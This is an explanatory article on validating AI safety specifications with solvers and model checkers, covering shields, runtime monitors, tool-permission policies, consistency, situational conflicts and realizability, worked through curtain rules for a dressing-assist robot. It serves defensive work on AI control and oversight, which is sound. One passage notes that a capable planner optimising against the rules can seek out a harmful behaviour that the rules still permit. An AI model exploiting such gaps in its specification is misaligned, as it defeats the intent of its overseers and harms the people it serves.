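# Checking a safety specification for an AI system with solvers, model checkers and other tools that do not use machine learning

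## What a safety specification is and how it can be wrong

A safety specification for an AI system is a written set of rules that divides the system's possible behaviours into permitted and forbidden ones. Engineers routinely write specifications for aircraft controllers and medical-device software, and developers now also write them for robots that help people at home and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling other programs. A specification may be a page of "when this happens, do that" sentences or a set of formulas in a logic. Before a specification is used to restrict a system, the people who wrote it can check it with programs that contain no trained model and whose results follow from fixed rules of logic or computation.

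### Rules as sets of traces

Such a check needs an exact definition of behaviour. A trace records one possible behaviour. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines a trace as a finite sequence of states. Each state holds the events that occur, a value for every measured quantity, and a time, which strictly increases from one state to the next. A rule set *R* permits exactly the traces that obey every rule in it, and *L*(*R*) is the set of those traces. Adding a rule to *R* either shrinks *L*(*R*) or leaves it unchanged.

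The people who write the rules also have in mind, however vaguely, a set of behaviours they would accept. A specification is wrong when this set differs from *L*(*R*), the set of traces the rules allow. *L*(*R*) may contain a trace the writers would reject or lack one they would want, and a single badly worded rule can cause both errors.

Feng and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a robot that helps a patient to dress. Its rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, in a restricted English of the form "when *trigger* then *response*", with "unless" for exceptions. Several of them concern the curtain, including these four:

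| Short name | Rule |
|---|---|
| Request rule | When the user asks for an open curtain, the robot opens it within 30 minutes, unless the user is under-dressed. |
| Signal rule | When the user asks for an open curtain, the robot immediately signals that it will open it, unless the user is under-dressed. |
| Follow-through rule | When the robot has given that signal, it opens the curtain within 20 minutes. |
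| Waiting rule | When the user asks for an open curtain, the robot does not open it within 40 minutes. |

No sensible robot would run all four. They are a stock of examples, and different selections from them have different faults.

If the user asks at minute 1 while under-dressed and nothing else happens, the trace satisfies the request rule, because the duty to open the curtain never arose. If the user is dressed when asking at minute 1, the trace satisfies the rule if the curtain opens at minute 3 and violates it if the curtain is still shut at minute 31. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the value of "under-dressed" that counts is the one at the moment of the request, a detail that is easy to miss in the English sentence.

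The robot controls the signal and the curtain. Everything else is its environment, including the user, the sensor that detects how dressed the user is, and a nurse who might pull the curtain. An assumption is a statement about the environment that must be true for the rules to work as intended, such as that the sensor can distinguish a nightgown from a bare shoulder. Authors often don't write their assumptions down.

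### Where a specification constrains an AI system

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an AI system's actions when they would break the specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed computing shields automatically from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time that use terms such as "always" or "within 30 minutes". They meant the method for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and may do harm while it explores. A shield does not need access to the system's inner workings and, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes it, intervenes only if the system would otherwise violate the specification.

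Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tool that takes a safety property, a model of the environment and a threshold from the user. For each action available in each state, the tool computes a risk, which is the probability of violating the property if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. One of their examples looks 15 steps ahead and uses a threshold of 0.05. A "pre-shield" offers the system only actions whose risk is at or below the threshold. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, it offers the least risky ones. A "post-shield" lets the system choose, then replaces the choice with a safe action if its risk is too high. The computed risks depend on which states somebody has labelled unsafe. If a dangerous state lacks the label, reaching it adds nothing to any action's risk, and the shield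 will let the system enter it.

For software agents, a safety specification is usually applied in a permission check before a tool call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a check, called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which uses a gateway between the agent and its tools. Once an operator attaches policies to the gateway, it blocks every call that no rule permits, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. A "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. The customer-service agent in AWS's example can process only the refunds that the rules allow, whatever its language model concludes. In such a check, the behaviour being judged is often a single request, which is a trace of length one.

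A runtime monitor has less power than either. It reads the trace as it grows and raises an alarm when the system breaks a rule, but it does not intervene in the action. Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization* that all such runtime checks catch an error only after some execution triggers it.

A specification can also define what must be proved about an AI system before it is deployed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

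### Why a proof carries over the errors of its specification

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether the system obeys the rules, from validation, which means checking whether they are the right rules. Lahiri compares the main methods of verification by how much they cover: tests cover finitely many inputs, runtime checks cover each execution as it happens, and proofs cover all possible inputs. Moving from tests to proofs makes verification much stronger but provides no further evidence that the rules are right.

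Let *B* be the set of traces that the system can produce while the assumptions hold. A successful proof shows that *B* is contained in *L*(*R*). It does not show that the people who wrote the specification would accept every trace in *B*. If *L*(*R*) contains a harmful trace, the system may produce it even though the proof is correct.

The request rule has an error of this kind. Suppose an engineer proves that the robot obeys it in every trace. In one trace, the user is fully dressed when asking for the curtain at minute 1, then begins to change clothes at minute 25. The rule depends only on whether the user is dressed at the moment of the request, so if the curtain is still shut, the robot must open it by minute 31, while the user is half-dressed. Under the proof, this counts as correct behaviour. A robot that did better by waiting until the user had finished changing would fail verification.

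Expert readers miss such errors too. Lahiri reports a two-line specification for a function that should return the elements common to two lists. GPT-4 wrote the specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both input lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. A function that always returns an empty list meets both conditions, so a verifier would have certified it. The specification should also have required every element common to both lists to appear in the result, which means using "if and only if" instead of "if … then". This is one example from a programming exercise, so it cannot show how often reviewers miss such errors.

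Dalrymple and colleagues add a reason to expect small errors to matter more as systems improve. A measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgements well in ordinary situations but diverge from them once a system optimises against it. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A robot that wanders at random through *L*(*R*) might never reach the one bad trace in it, but a capable planner that gains something from that trace will find it.

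Having a language model write the formal rules from a plain-language description does not help either. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) observes that this "only relocates the trust problem". The translation can be wrong, so somebody has to compare it with what the user meant. Lahiri notes that a specification has no oracle (independent source of right answers) other than the user.

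Safeguarded AI, a research programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million, has drawn the practical consequence most plainly. In February 2025 it still planned to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would monitor other AI agents and keep them safe. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), describes building this system from a formal world model, safety specifications and several machine-learning components. By November, ARIA had given up developing its own machine-learning components because general-purpose models were gaining the needed abilities faster than it had expected. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme shifted its focus to a general toolkit for mathematical assurance.

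In the new plan, AI agents write most of the proofs and a small trusted program checks them. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people need to understand and audit these carefully. She says auditing should reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the curtain, the edge case is a user who starts to change clothes after asking. A counterexample would be the full minute-by-minute trace that ends with the curtain open while the user is changing. The hidden assumption is that people who are dressed when they ask will still be dressed half an hour later. The thesis describes what a funder hopes to build and offers no evidence yet that auditors with such tools find more errors. Its claim about where trust concentrates doesn't need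 that evidence, because it follows from what a proof is.

The effect of errors in the assumptions can be partly calculated. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. A proof that the system meets its specification in that model then justifies a belief of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system will meet it over those steps. If ε is one in a thousand and *n* is 1,000, that is about 37 per cent. Some object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. That reply is fair for beliefs somebody wrote down, but weaker for beliefs nobody noticed. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that the specification is wrong.

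### What solvers and model checkers do

Tools that do not use machine learning can help validate a specification only where its rules have a fixed meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to specification on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything people might want). At level 2, the rules are in natural language and a black-box AI system interprets them, so there is no definite set *L*(*R*) for a tool to examine. Most checks in this field apply to level 3 specifications, which are hand-written formal rules for limited properties.

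The first kind of tool is the SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"). It takes a formula that combines logical connectives with numbers and other data, and checks whether any values of the variables make the formula true. If some do, the solver returns "satisfiable" and a set of such values. If none do, it returns "unsatisfiable", often with a subset of the conditions that cannot all be true together. On hard formulas it may run out of time without reaching an answer.

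A small case can be solved by hand. Suppose the robot follows the signal rule and the follow-through rule. Does it thereby obey the request rule? Let *x* be the number of minutes from the request of a dressed user to the opening of the curtain. The signal goes out at the moment of the request, so the two rules together require *x* ≤ 20. A breach of the request rule means *x* > 30. The trick is to give the solver the breach and let it search for one:

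*x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 20 and *x* > 30

No number is both at most 20 and greater than 30, so the formula is unsatisfiable, no breach exists, and the answer to the question is yes. If the limit in the follow-through rule is 40 minutes instead of 20, the formula becomes *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 40 and *x* > 30, and *x* = 35 makes it true. In this counterexample, the user asks at minute 0, the robot signals, and the curtain opens at minute 35, which breaks the request rule. Feng and colleagues reach the same two results for these rules.

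Full rule sets need more than one variable, because a trace may contain any number of requests and openings. Feng and colleagues therefore use formulas that range over collections of events, and their solver has to find how many events a solution needs. Some simple-looking formulas of this kind have no finite solution. One of their examples requires a collection to contain 0 and, for each number in it, a larger one, so the collection can't be finite. For most of their checks, they describe a behaviour of interest as a second set of traces and use the solver to determine whether it overlaps with *L*(*R*). They applied the method to 233 rules from nine case studies.

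A model checker takes a model of a system and a property that the system should have. The model lists the states the system can be in and the steps between them, including steps that the environment chooses. The checker searches every behaviour of the model for one that breaks the property, and returns either a confirmation that the property holds or a counterexample trace. For example, if the robot in the model sets off for the curtain after a request but turns back whenever the user calls, checking the request rule would return a trace in which the user calls every few minutes and the curtain is still shut at minute 31. Probabilistic model checkers, on which Pranger and Könighofer's shields depend, take a model whose steps have probabilities and compute the highest and lowest probability, over all policies, that the property holds. If the model contains opponents, the calculation can assume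 that they act in the worst possible way. All of these results apply only to the model, so a checker can't find a violation that depends on a step the model leaves out.

### Five questions about the rules

No tool can compare *L*(*R*) with a set that the authors have in mind but have not written down. But tools can fully or partly answer several narrower questions, each of which exposes a different kind of fault.

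1. Can any behaviour obey all the rules? After a request from a dressed user, the request rule demands an open curtain within 30 minutes and the waiting rule demands a closed one for 40. A robot with both rules stays within them only as long as no dressed user asks.

2. Can a system obey the rules against any environment that the assumptions allow? A trace in which everything goes well may depend on the user's cooperation. If a visitor can hold the curtain shut for an hour, no robot can guarantee the request rule, although plenty of traces obey it.

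3. Do the rules constrain anything? With a faulty sensor that reports every user as under-dressed, the robot would obey the request rule perfectly and never touch the curtain. AWS gives an example from tool permissions: a policy that allows a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100.

4. What do the rules leave open? The exception in the request rule releases the robot from its duty to open the curtain on an under-dressed user. It does not forbid the robot to open it anyway.

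5. Can the language of the rules state what their authors mean? A check that looks only at the current request cannot require that an approval came before a transfer. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a second policy language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier events in the same session. Other requirements resist any language now available. Dalrymple and colleagues take the case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice: whether a piece of advice does harm can depend on facts far outside the conversation, and there are cases in which people disagree about whether anyone was harmed at all.

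## Consistency: whether the rules can all be obeyed

A rule set *R* is consistent, or satisfiable, if at least one trace obeys every rule in it, so that *L*(*R*) is not empty. A solver can test this directly. The documentation of Hanfor, a tool for checking requirements, gives a simple inconsistent set in which one rule requires that *A* never hold and another requires that *A* always hold. No system can obey both, so somebody has to delete or change one of them.

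Most rules for AI systems instead begin with a trigger, and they require nothing if that trigger never occurs. The request rule and the waiting rule clash as soon as a dressed user asks for the curtain, but a day when nobody speaks to the robot satisfies both. A day without any events satisfies every set of "when … then" rules, no matter what the rules require. A solver that checks only for satisfiability will return such a day and report that the rules are consistent.

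A set of rules can also have satisfying traces that are hard for developers to find. *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, 2019) describes how separate parts of a program that implement two clashing rules may write to the same variable, so that its value depends on when each part runs. Some runs obey both rules, so testers can easily miss the runs that don't.

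### Rules that cannot be triggered without a breach

Feng and colleagues define a stricter test, applied to one rule at a time. A rule is vacuously conflicting in *R* if no trace in *L*(*R*) triggers it. So whenever its trigger occurs, the system will break some rule in the set, whatever it does next.

For example, suppose a dressed user asks for an open curtain at minute 0. The request rule requires an opening at some minute from 0 to 30, but the waiting rule forbids any opening from minute 0 to minute 40. No trace with such a request obeys both rules, so the request rule is vacuously conflicting.

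A vacuous-conflict check flags only the request rule, even if the mistake is in the waiting rule that contradicts it. The waiting rule has no exception for under-dressed users, so a request from an under-dressed user triggers it. The robot can then leave the curtain shut without breaking any rule, so the waiting rule passes the check.

To run the check, the tool adds a statement, which Feng and colleagues call a fact, that the trigger occurs. For the request rule, the fact is that at some moment a dressed user asks for the curtain to be open. The solver looks for a trace that obeys all the rules and contains the fact. If no such trace exists, the rule is vacuously conflicting.

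### From a rule to a formula

The solver needs the rules and the fact in first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there exists". Feng and colleagues' translation turns each kind of event into a class of objects, and each object has a time. Another class holds the measurements taken at each moment, such as whether the user is under-dressed. Before translating, the tool rewrites every "unless" as part of a condition, so "unless the user is under-dressed" becomes "if the user is not under-dressed".

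In slightly simplified notation, let *q* stand for a request, *o* for an opening of the curtain, and *t* for the time of an event in minutes. The query then contains these formulas:

- Request rule: ∀*q* ( dressed(*q*) → ∃*o* ( *t*(*q*) ≤ *t*(*o*) ≤ *t*(*q*) + 30 ) )
- Waiting rule: ∀*q* ¬∃*o* ( *t*(*q*) ≤ *t*(*o*) ≤ *t*(*q*) + 40 )
- Fact: ∃*q* dressed(*q*)

The tool adds an axiom that allows only one set of measurements for each moment. Otherwise the solver could return a solution in which a user is both dressed and under-dressed at minute 1. Feng and colleagues sketch a proof that the combined formula has a solution exactly when some trace obeys the rules and contains the fact. A solution therefore converts back into a trace, and "unsatisfiable" means no such trace exists.

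Here the answer is "unsatisfiable", and the proof is short:

1. By the fact, there is a request *q*₁ from a dressed user.
2. By the request rule, there is an opening *o*₁ with *t*(*q*₁) ≤ *t*(*o*₁) ≤ *t*(*q*₁) + 30.
3. By the waiting rule, *t*(*o*₁) does not lie between *t*(*q*₁) and *t*(*q*₁) + 40.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

### Tracing the contradiction to its clauses

The word "unsatisfiable" is little help to a lawyer or nurse who has written 30 rules. Feng and colleagues' tool uses the proof to identify which rules were involved in the contradiction. Each step of the proof records the formula derived, the kind of inference, and the earlier steps it depends on. The tool starts at the final contradiction and follows these dependencies backwards. Any rule it doesn't reach was not used to derive the contradiction.

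The tool applies the same idea within each rule. It tracks which part of the formula came from which trigger, condition, response or deadline in the English text, then highlights the parts that cause the contradiction. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a formula requires every event *A* to be followed by an event *B* within 10 minutes. Another describes an *A* for which every *B* comes at least 20 minutes later and meets a complicated condition *p*. The time limits alone contradict each other, so the tool leaves *p* unmarked, and the rule writers know that rewriting *p* would not help.

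Too much detail can make such a diagnosis hard to find. Early versions of the tool printed every measurement at every moment of a conflict. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, kept only the measurements that appear in the triggers and exceptions of the conflicting rules, which removed more than 80 per cent of the measurements. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each resolved a conflict faster with the new version. This is weak evidence because each person used the two versions on different rule sets, and the new version also had an editor with autocomplete.

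### Shrinking an unsatisfiable core

The rules that appear in a proof of unsatisfiability form an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the rules that already contradict one another once the fact holds. A core may contain more rules than it needs, because a solver doesn't always find the most direct proof. The usual way to shrink it is to delete rules one at a time:

1. Remove one rule from the core and run the solver again.
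2. If the remaining rules are still unsatisfiable, leave the removed rule out for good.
3. If they have become satisfiable, put the rule back.
4. Move on to the next rule, until each has had its turn.

A single pass is enough. If removing a rule makes the set satisfiable, removing more rules keeps it satisfiable, so later deletions cannot make that rule unnecessary. Checking a core of *n* rules takes *n* solver runs, and every rule left at the end is needed for the contradiction.

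The order of deletion matters in the example of the four curtain rules, which are the request, signal, follow-through and waiting rules. The fact that a dressed user asks stays fixed. Deleting the request rule first leaves three rules that still contradict each other, because the signal and follow-through rules together require an opening within 20 minutes and the waiting rule forbids it. Removing any of these three ends the contradiction, so they form a core. If the signal rule is deleted first instead, the follow-through rule can be deleted too, which leaves a core of only the request and waiting rules.

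Both cores are minimal, and an author who sees only one of them may make a poor repair. Deleting the request rule would resolve the two-rule core, but the robot would still be unable to obey the other three rules whenever a dressed user asks. Changing the waiting rule resolves both cores. Feng and colleagues note that some earlier tools for such rules compared them in pairs. That isn't enough to find the three-rule core, because a robot can obey any two of the signal, follow-through and waiting rules after a dressed user's request.

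### Conflicts that depend on what has already happened

Rules that can be obeyed together on most days may still conflict on others, as two further curtain rules from Feng and colleagues do. The support rule requires the robot to open the curtain within 40 minutes of a call for support. The delay rule forbids the robot to open the curtain for 30 minutes after a dressed user asks for it to be opened. Neither rule is vacuously conflicting, since the robot can obey both on a day with only a support call or only a request.

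Now suppose the support call comes at minute 1, and a dressed user asks at minute 11 while the curtain is still shut. The support rule requires the robot to open the curtain by minute 41, but the delay rule forbids opening it from minute 11 to minute 41. At minute 11 the robot has not yet broken a rule, but it can no longer avoid breaking one. If the user had asked at minute 10, the ban would have covered minutes 10 to 40, and the robot could have obeyed both rules by opening the curtain at minute 41.

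Feng and colleagues call this a situational conflict. A situation is a complete record of events and measurements up to the moment a rule is triggered. It may also fix some later measurements, such as whether the user will still be dressed, but it leaves all later events open. The situation is feasible if nothing in the record has yet broken a rule. A rule is situationally conflicting if, in some feasible situation, every continuation that agrees with the fixed measurements breaks a rule. A vacuous conflict is the extreme case, where this happens in every situation that triggers the rule.

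Kolyakov and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. An assistive robot must call the emergency services within 300 seconds of a smoke alarm. Another rule protects a person who is on the floor and does not consent to such a call. The two rules conflict if the alarm sounds while that person is on the floor. Each looks reasonable on its own, and someone could easily write one without thinking of the other.

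Situational conflicts are harder to find because the solver has to determine whether there is a history whose continuations *all* fail, whereas for a vacuous conflict it only has to determine whether a certain trace exists. An ordinary satisfiability query searches for one set of values and does not directly express the "all".

Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on the fact that every duty or ban in their rule language covers one unbroken stretch of time. A duty to open the curtain is certain to fail if bans on opening it cover all the time left. They call a duty or ban "active" if a rule has triggered it and the system has not yet fulfilled or broken it. It is "forced" if it is active and no permitted fallback remains, and "blocked" if an opposing forced duty or ban makes it impossible to fulfil. The solver then searches for a reachable moment when a rule is triggered but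 its response is already blocked. An ordinary query can express this search because it only has to establish whether such a moment exists.

These definitions are circular, because whether a duty is forced can depend on whether its fallback is blocked, and another forced duty may block that fallback. Expanding every definition in advance would make the formula grow exponentially, so the solver expands each one only when a candidate solution needs it. Once the tool has found a conflict, it states the situation as a set of facts and runs a plain satisfiability check on them. It then reports the history that leads to the dead end and the clauses responsible, which it takes from the proof.

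Every conflict the method reports is real, but it does not find all of them. It misses what Feng and colleagues call transitive situational conflicts, in which the blocking duty arises only later. An example adapted from theirs has four rules about a robot that also changes bandages:

- After a request, the robot opens the curtain within 5 minutes.
- After it starts a bandage change, it does not open the curtain within 4 minutes.
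- After a wound alarm, it starts a bandage change within 3 minutes.
- After a request, it does not start a bandage change within 1 minute.

The robot starts a bandage change at minute 0, so the curtain must stay shut until after minute 4. At minute 1 the user asks for the curtain to be opened and the wound alarm sounds. The robot must open the curtain by minute 6. It must also start another bandage change after minute 2 and no later than minute 4, and that change will keep the curtain shut past minute 6. The request at minute 1 has made a breach certain, but the method doesn't flag it, because no single ban yet covers the whole period in which the robot must open the curtain. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the method would flag the bandage rule once the second change had begun, which is after the breach became certain.

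It makes sense to repair vacuous conflicts first, as *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends, because every situation that triggers a vacuously conflicting rule is also a situational conflict. Unrepaired conflicts also distort other checks. Suppose the request and waiting rules stay in the set, and a solver checks whether the set permits a particular harm after a dressed user's request. The solver will find no such trace in *L*(*R*), because *L*(*R*) contains no trace with such a request. The rules will appear to prevent the harm, but the robot will still have to act when a dressed user asks for the curtain.

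### Real-time inconsistency

Engineers in the car industry encountered dead ends of this kind more than a decade earlier. In *rt-Inconsistency*, Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) call a set of requirements rt-inconsistent ("real-time inconsistent") if some finite stretch of behaviour obeys all of them but every infinite continuation of it breaks at least one.

One example concerns a car's infrared lamps. At every moment a diagnostic test signal is on, the lamps must stay off for the next 6 seconds but come on within 10. Suppose the signal comes on at second 4, with the lamps off, and goes off at second 10. The lamps must then be on by second 14 but stay off until second 16. A short enough signal would cause no conflict, because the ban would end before the deadline.

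Post and colleagues offer two repairs. An engineer can delete or weaken the 6-second requirement, or add requirements that the signal last at most 3 seconds and then stay off for at least 10. Adding requirements can repair an rt-inconsistent set because the behaviour that leads to the dead end then breaks a rule before reaching it. It can never repair a plainly inconsistent set, because it can only remove traces from *L*(*R*).

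This second kind of repair needs care when the new rule restricts something outside the system's control, because such a rule is really an assumption about the environment. For example, a new curtain rule could forbid users from asking for the curtain in the 40 minutes after a support call. This would remove the conflict between the support and delay rules from the specification, but a user who had never heard of the new rule could still ask.

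Rt-inconsistency and situational conflict describe nearly the same fault. Feng and colleagues tie the dead end to the triggering of a particular rule and allow some future measurements to be fixed, while Post and colleagues accept any dead end. Neither definition determines whether a system could avoid the dead end. A robot that opens the curtain as soon as support is called never reaches the dead end at minute 11, but it is a separate question whether some strategy avoids every dead end whatever the user does. Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020) place rt-consistency between the existence of a good trace and a full game between system and environment in *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency*.

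To find rt-inconsistencies, Post and colleagues turn each requirement into an automaton, a diagram of phases with clocks that measure how long each phase lasts. They combine these into one automaton that tracks all the requirements. A model checker then searches it for a deadlock, a state from which time cannot pass without breaking a requirement. If it finds one, the path to that state is the counterexample.

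They tried this on six sets of requirements from car projects at Bosch, all of which had been through a thorough review and had passed the plain satisfiability test. The check exposed an error in three of the sets, one of which needed a major revision. Bosch's engineers agreed that these were errors and fixed them. Six sets from one company can't establish how common such errors are, but they show that plain satisfiability and careful human review can both miss errors that engineers consider worth fixing.

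Hanfor now checks for plain consistency, real-time consistency and rules that are never triggered. Its developers at the University of Freiburg designed it for teams that combine human review with formal analysis. Becker, Dietsch and colleagues report in *Hanfor* that it has been used in several industry projects. They say it lets teams have less experienced staff formalise requirements. Hauff, Henkel and colleagues, also in a paper titled *Hanfor*, describe a later version that adds reports and lightweight checks and runs the formal analysis from within the tool.

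### How much computation the checks need

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard language for rules about traces, with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast general method exists.

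Much of the difficulty comes from combining rules. If the automaton for each rule has four states, 20 rules can produce 4²⁰ (about a trillion) combinations of states, although a good tool visits only a fraction of them. Deadlines add to the difficulty because LTL has no operator for "within 30 minutes". With one step per minute, the formula must list 31 alternatives, from "now" to "30 steps from now". With one step per second, a one-day deadline needs 86,401 alternatives.

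First-order logic, which Feng and colleagues use, has no such bound. No program can decide satisfiability for every first-order formula, so a solver may never reach an answer. But their tool took less than a minute on a laptop for each of their nine rule sets, which had 15 to 39 rules. The theoretical limits are a reason to expect occasional failures, but they give little indication of how often failures will happen.

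The model-checking approach has run into time and memory limits more often. Langenfeld and colleagues report that in a case study using Post and colleagues' method, the longest analysis took over 90 minutes, and others ran out of memory and gave no result. Their own method turns the requirements into a program and analyses it with software verification tools. It can also check timed requirements in small groups, such as all pairs, combining each group with all the untimed requirements. Langenfeld and colleagues expect most rt-inconsistencies to show up in small groups.

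However, a small group of rules can be rt-inconsistent when the whole set is not, and the reverse, because adding a rule can create a dead end or remove one. For the same reason, deleting rules one at a time, which shrinks an unsatisfiable core, works for rt-inconsistency only if the history that leads to the dead end is held fixed. Jéron and colleagues rule out false alarms by replaying each history that leads to a dead end in the group against the remaining rules. If the history breaks none of them, the dead end is real for the whole set. If it breaks one, they add that rule to the group and search again.

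They also tested a pairwise check called partial consistency, which looks for two requirements that a system can satisfy separately but never together. On one of their benchmark sets, this check found nothing in 55 seconds, while their search for rt-inconsistencies found one in 21 seconds. A pass from a simpler test, or from a search that covers only some groups, is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than a pass from a complete search. A run that stops because it runs out of time or memory is not a pass, and the team can claim one only for the groups it finished checking.

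## Realizability: whether a system can obey the rules whatever its environment does

Opening the curtain as soon as the user calls for support avoids the dead end between the support rule and the delay rule only if no ban on opening is in force at that moment. Suppose a dressed user calls for support and asks for an open curtain at minute 0, then asks again at minute 10. The support rule requires the robot to open the curtain by minute 40. The first request bans opening until minute 30, and the second extends the ban to minute 40, which covers all the time the robot has. The user controls the call and both requests, so no robot can prevent this.

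The two rules are still consistent, but they are not realizable. A specification is realizable if some strategy obeys the rules in every environment the assumptions allow. A strategy is a fixed way of choosing the system's next action based on everything that has happened so far.

A proof can succeed even when the rules it relies on are unrealizable. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes student teams who formalised requirements for a system's components, then used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole system. Every team completed the proof, but some had written component requirements that contradicted each other under certain inputs, so nobody could have built components that met them.

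### A game against the environment

Realizability is usually described as a game. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs, such as a support call or a request, and the system then chooses its outputs, such as opening the curtain. The system wins if the resulting trace obeys every rule. Three conditions on the rules are easy to confuse:

- **Consistency:** some inputs and some outputs together obey the rules.
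- **Obedience with foresight:** for every sequence of inputs, some sequence of outputs obeys the rules.
- **Realizability:** a single strategy obeys the rules for every sequence of inputs, and it chooses each output without knowing later inputs.

Suppose a rule tells the robot to lay out each evening the shirt that the user will ask for in the morning. Every request has a correct shirt, so a robot that could foresee the request could obey. A real robot has to choose first, and the user can then ask for a different shirt.

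The curtain rules need an assumption to be realizable. One candidate is that requests from dressed users come more than 30 minutes apart, so one ban ends before the next begins. Whether this is enough depends on what happens at the exact moment a ban ends.

We first assume that time is continuous and that a request at time *q* forbids opening the curtain until *q* + 30 but allows it at *q* + 30 itself. After a support call at time *s*, the robot opens the curtain immediately if no ban is in force, and otherwise as soon as the ban ends. If the latest request came at *q* ≤ *s*, the ban ends no later than *s* + 30, which is ten minutes before the deadline. The next request comes after *q* + 30, too late to extend the ban. This strategy works for every pattern of calls and requests that the assumption allows, so the rules are realizable.

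Feng and colleagues, however, define a ban so that it includes its last moment. The robot must then open the curtain after *q* + 30, and there is no earliest time at which it can do so. If it plans to wait a further *d* minutes, the user can ask again *d*/2 minutes into that wait. If the support call came at *q*, the new ban lasts beyond the deadline. Every sequence of requests leaves a gap in which the robot could have opened the curtain, but the robot can't tell in advance how short the gap will be. The rules are therefore unrealizable, even though a robot that knew every request in advance could obey them.

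The problem remains if the clock counts whole minutes. A request at minute 0 keeps the curtain shut through minute 30, and the assumption allows another request at minute 31, before the robot acts in that minute. Assuming at least 32 minutes between requests solves the problem on either clock, because it always leaves minute 31 free.

### Computing who wins

Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, define realizability through "viable" states. A state records whatever matters from the past, such as how many minutes remain to answer a support call. In slightly simplified notation:

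Viable(*s*) = ∀*a* ( *A*(*s*, *a*) → ∃*s*′ ( *G*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ∧ Viable(*s*′) ) )

A state *s* is viable if, for every input *a* that the assumptions *A* allow in *s*, the system can take a step that obeys the rules *G* and leads to a viable state *s*′. The specification is realizable if at least one permitted starting state is viable.

The definition is circular, so it is taken to mean the largest set of states that satisfies it, called the greatest fixed point. If there are finitely many states, a program can compute this set by starting with all of them and deleting each one in which some allowed input leaves the system without a permitted step to a remaining state. It repeats the deletions until a round removes nothing.

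For the support and delay rules on a whole-minute clock, without any assumption about requests, the deletion runs as follows:

1. Suppose an unanswered support call has one minute left. If the user asks for the curtain in that minute, the robot must open it and must not open it. The program deletes every state of this kind.
2. Suppose two minutes are left. A request in the next minute forces the robot to wait, which leads to a state that the program has already deleted. It deletes these states too.
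3. The same reasoning removes states with three minutes left, then four, and so on up to 40.
4. In round 41, only states without an unanswered call remain. If the user calls for support and asks for the curtain in the same minute, the robot must wait, and 40 minutes are left. The program deletes these states as well.

Nothing remains, so the rules are unrealizable. With the 32-minute assumption, the deletion stops earlier and the starting state survives.

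This procedure is enough for rules that a finite trace can break, including all rules with deadlines, but not for goals that a system must keep achieving without a fixed deadline. A fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity(1), covers many such goals. Besides rules about the starting state and each step, a GR(1) specification contains one long-run condition: if each of the environment conditions *e*₁, …, *e*ₘ holds infinitely often, then each of the system's goals *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ must hold infinitely often. For example, if the hallway is clear again and again, the robot must keep returning to both the user and its charger.

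Let Pre(*X*) be the set of states from which the system can make a permitted step into *X* whatever allowed input comes next. The algorithm that Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues set out in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2012) computes the winning states with three nested fixed points:

ν*Z*. ⋀ⱼ μ*Y*. ⋁ᵢ ν*X*. [ (*s*ⱼ ∧ Pre(*Z*)) ∨ Pre(*Y*) ∨ (¬*e*ᵢ ∧ Pre(*X*)) ]

The symbol ν means starting with all states and shrinking the set, while μ means starting with none and growing it. From the inside outwards, the sets work like this:

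- ***X*** contains states in which the robot can wait while some environment condition is false, for example while the hallway is blocked. If the hallway stays blocked forever, the assumption has failed and the robot has no further duty to reach its goals.
- ***Y*** grows outwards from one goal. It collects the states from which the robot can get closer to that goal or wait in the way just described.
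- ***Z*** shrinks to the states from which the robot can reach every goal and, after reaching one, can still go on to all the others.

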